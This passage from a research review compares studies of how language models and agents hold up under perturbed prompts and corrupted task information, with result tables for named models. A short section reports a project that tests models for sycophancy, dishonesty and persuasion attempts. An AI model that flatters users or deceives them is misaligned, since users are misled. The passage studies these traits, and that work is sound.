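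Many of these changes go well beyond rewording. One task asked how much value an acquisition would add. The answer required multiplying the target's earnings by the difference between two valuation multiples. The perturbation deleted one multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent ignored the missing term and answered $2,097 million instead of $5,872 million. The test measures whether an agent notices and repairs bad information, which probably depends on capability more than tolerance of typos does.

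The link between capability and robustness was weak in the study by Xu and colleagues, which measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and robustness by the loss relative to the clean score. The rank correlation between the index and robustness, calculated from their tables, is about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. With ten models, it would have to be around 0.65 to be statistically significant. However, the three models with the highest index values lost less than half as much as the others on average.

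Three developers had two models in the test, and their results show why it says little about families.

| Model | Index | APEX-Agents, clean | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84 | 4.4% | 32 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88 | 46.6% | 28 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40 | 2.5% | 32 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68 | 14.1% | 24 | 31.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72 | 27.4% | 16 | 55.6% |
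| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56 | 40.5% | 24 | 22.1% |

The two DeepSeek models have almost the same index value and similar clean scores, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. That difference is too large to explain by a few unlucky clean runs. On Toolathlon their losses were nearly equal. Of the two GLM models, the one that was more robust on one benchmark was less robust on the other. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between robustness on the two benchmarks is only about 0.05. If robustness to bad information were a stable trait of a family, or even of a model, that correlation should be higher.

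Some of the disagreement is surely noise. Each model attempted each clean task only once, so one task changes the clean score by 4 points. GLM-5.2's clean score on Toolathlon is four successes in 25 tasks. With three successes and the same perturbed results, its loss would have been 41% instead of 56%. The 25 Toolathlon tasks were also the ones, out of the benchmark's 79, for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample.

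Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on APEX-Agents, but this result is especially suspect. It has the third-highest index value, yet its clean score was the lowest of all ten models and 28 points below its predecessor's. A technical problem with the agent software or the half-hour time limit may have lowered its scores in both conditions. If it had matched its predecessor's clean score of 68 and kept its perturbed score of 39, it would have lost 43%, one of the largest losses on APEX-Agents.

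The index values may also come from different settings than the test. Xu and colleagues took the highest published value for each model, usually at maximum reasoning effort, but their records don't include the effort level for every model in their own runs.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose which part of each task to alter and how, and it seems to have written the alterations too. This could have given it an advantage that helps explain its small loss on APEX-Agents. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its closest relative, had the largest loss on that benchmark, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about as much as the average model on Toolathlon. These results don't look like a same-family effect, though only a test with a second generator could show how much the choice of generator mattered.

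### Alignment tests

A five-day project in 2026 applied prompt perturbation to alignment tests, which check for traits such as dishonesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than skill. It covered 14 models with a wide range of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o mini wrote 26 variations of each prompt, GPT-4o judged honesty and attempts at persuasion, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged sycophancy.

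The project found no general relationship between capability and sensitivity. Its one clear trend was that presenting a situation as hypothetical increased sycophancy more in less capable models. That correlation comes largely from a few weak Llama models, so it could reflect something about Llama rather than capability. It could also be due to chance, since 26 variations and three tests gave dozens of possible correlations.

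The project estimated a noise floor from 20 repeats of each original prompt. In the sycophancy test, changing the wording moved nearly every model's score more than repeating the prompt did. But the project used only seven original prompts, and many scores were close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. The project also used judges from two developers, but the two judges never graded the same answers, so this did not protect against judge bias.

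### The studies side by side

The table lists the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed in this section. "Models per family" counts the models in each study's main comparison.

| Study | Capability control | Models per family | Generator | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Score on the same dataset | 1 to 3 | Unnamed model for paraphrases, scripts for noise | None | Models are steadier on easy tasks; little evidence about families |
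| Kostić and colleagues | Size; clean scores allow matching | 2 to 6 | Llama 3.3 70B, also tested | Unnamed model for AMEGA only | No consistent effect of size; small family gaps at equal MMLU scores |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | Size | 1 or 2 | None, fixed templates | None | Large gaps between single models; family and recipe inseparable |
| *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* | Size within a series | 2 to 25 | None in the main test, fixed templates | None | Larger models are steadier internally; no family leads throughout |
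| *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* | Order of size within a series | 2 to 5 | None, existing characters | None | Strong family effect on repeated answers; unclear for changed prompts |
| Chan and colleagues | Clean result subtracted | 2 and 4 | None, scripts | None | Family ranking depends on the perturbation |
| Xu and colleagues | Artificial Analysis index | 1 or 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also tested | The benchmarks' own graders | Weak link with capability; large gaps within families |
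| Project on alignment tests | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 models in total | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the test | One capability trend, resting largely on weak Llama models |
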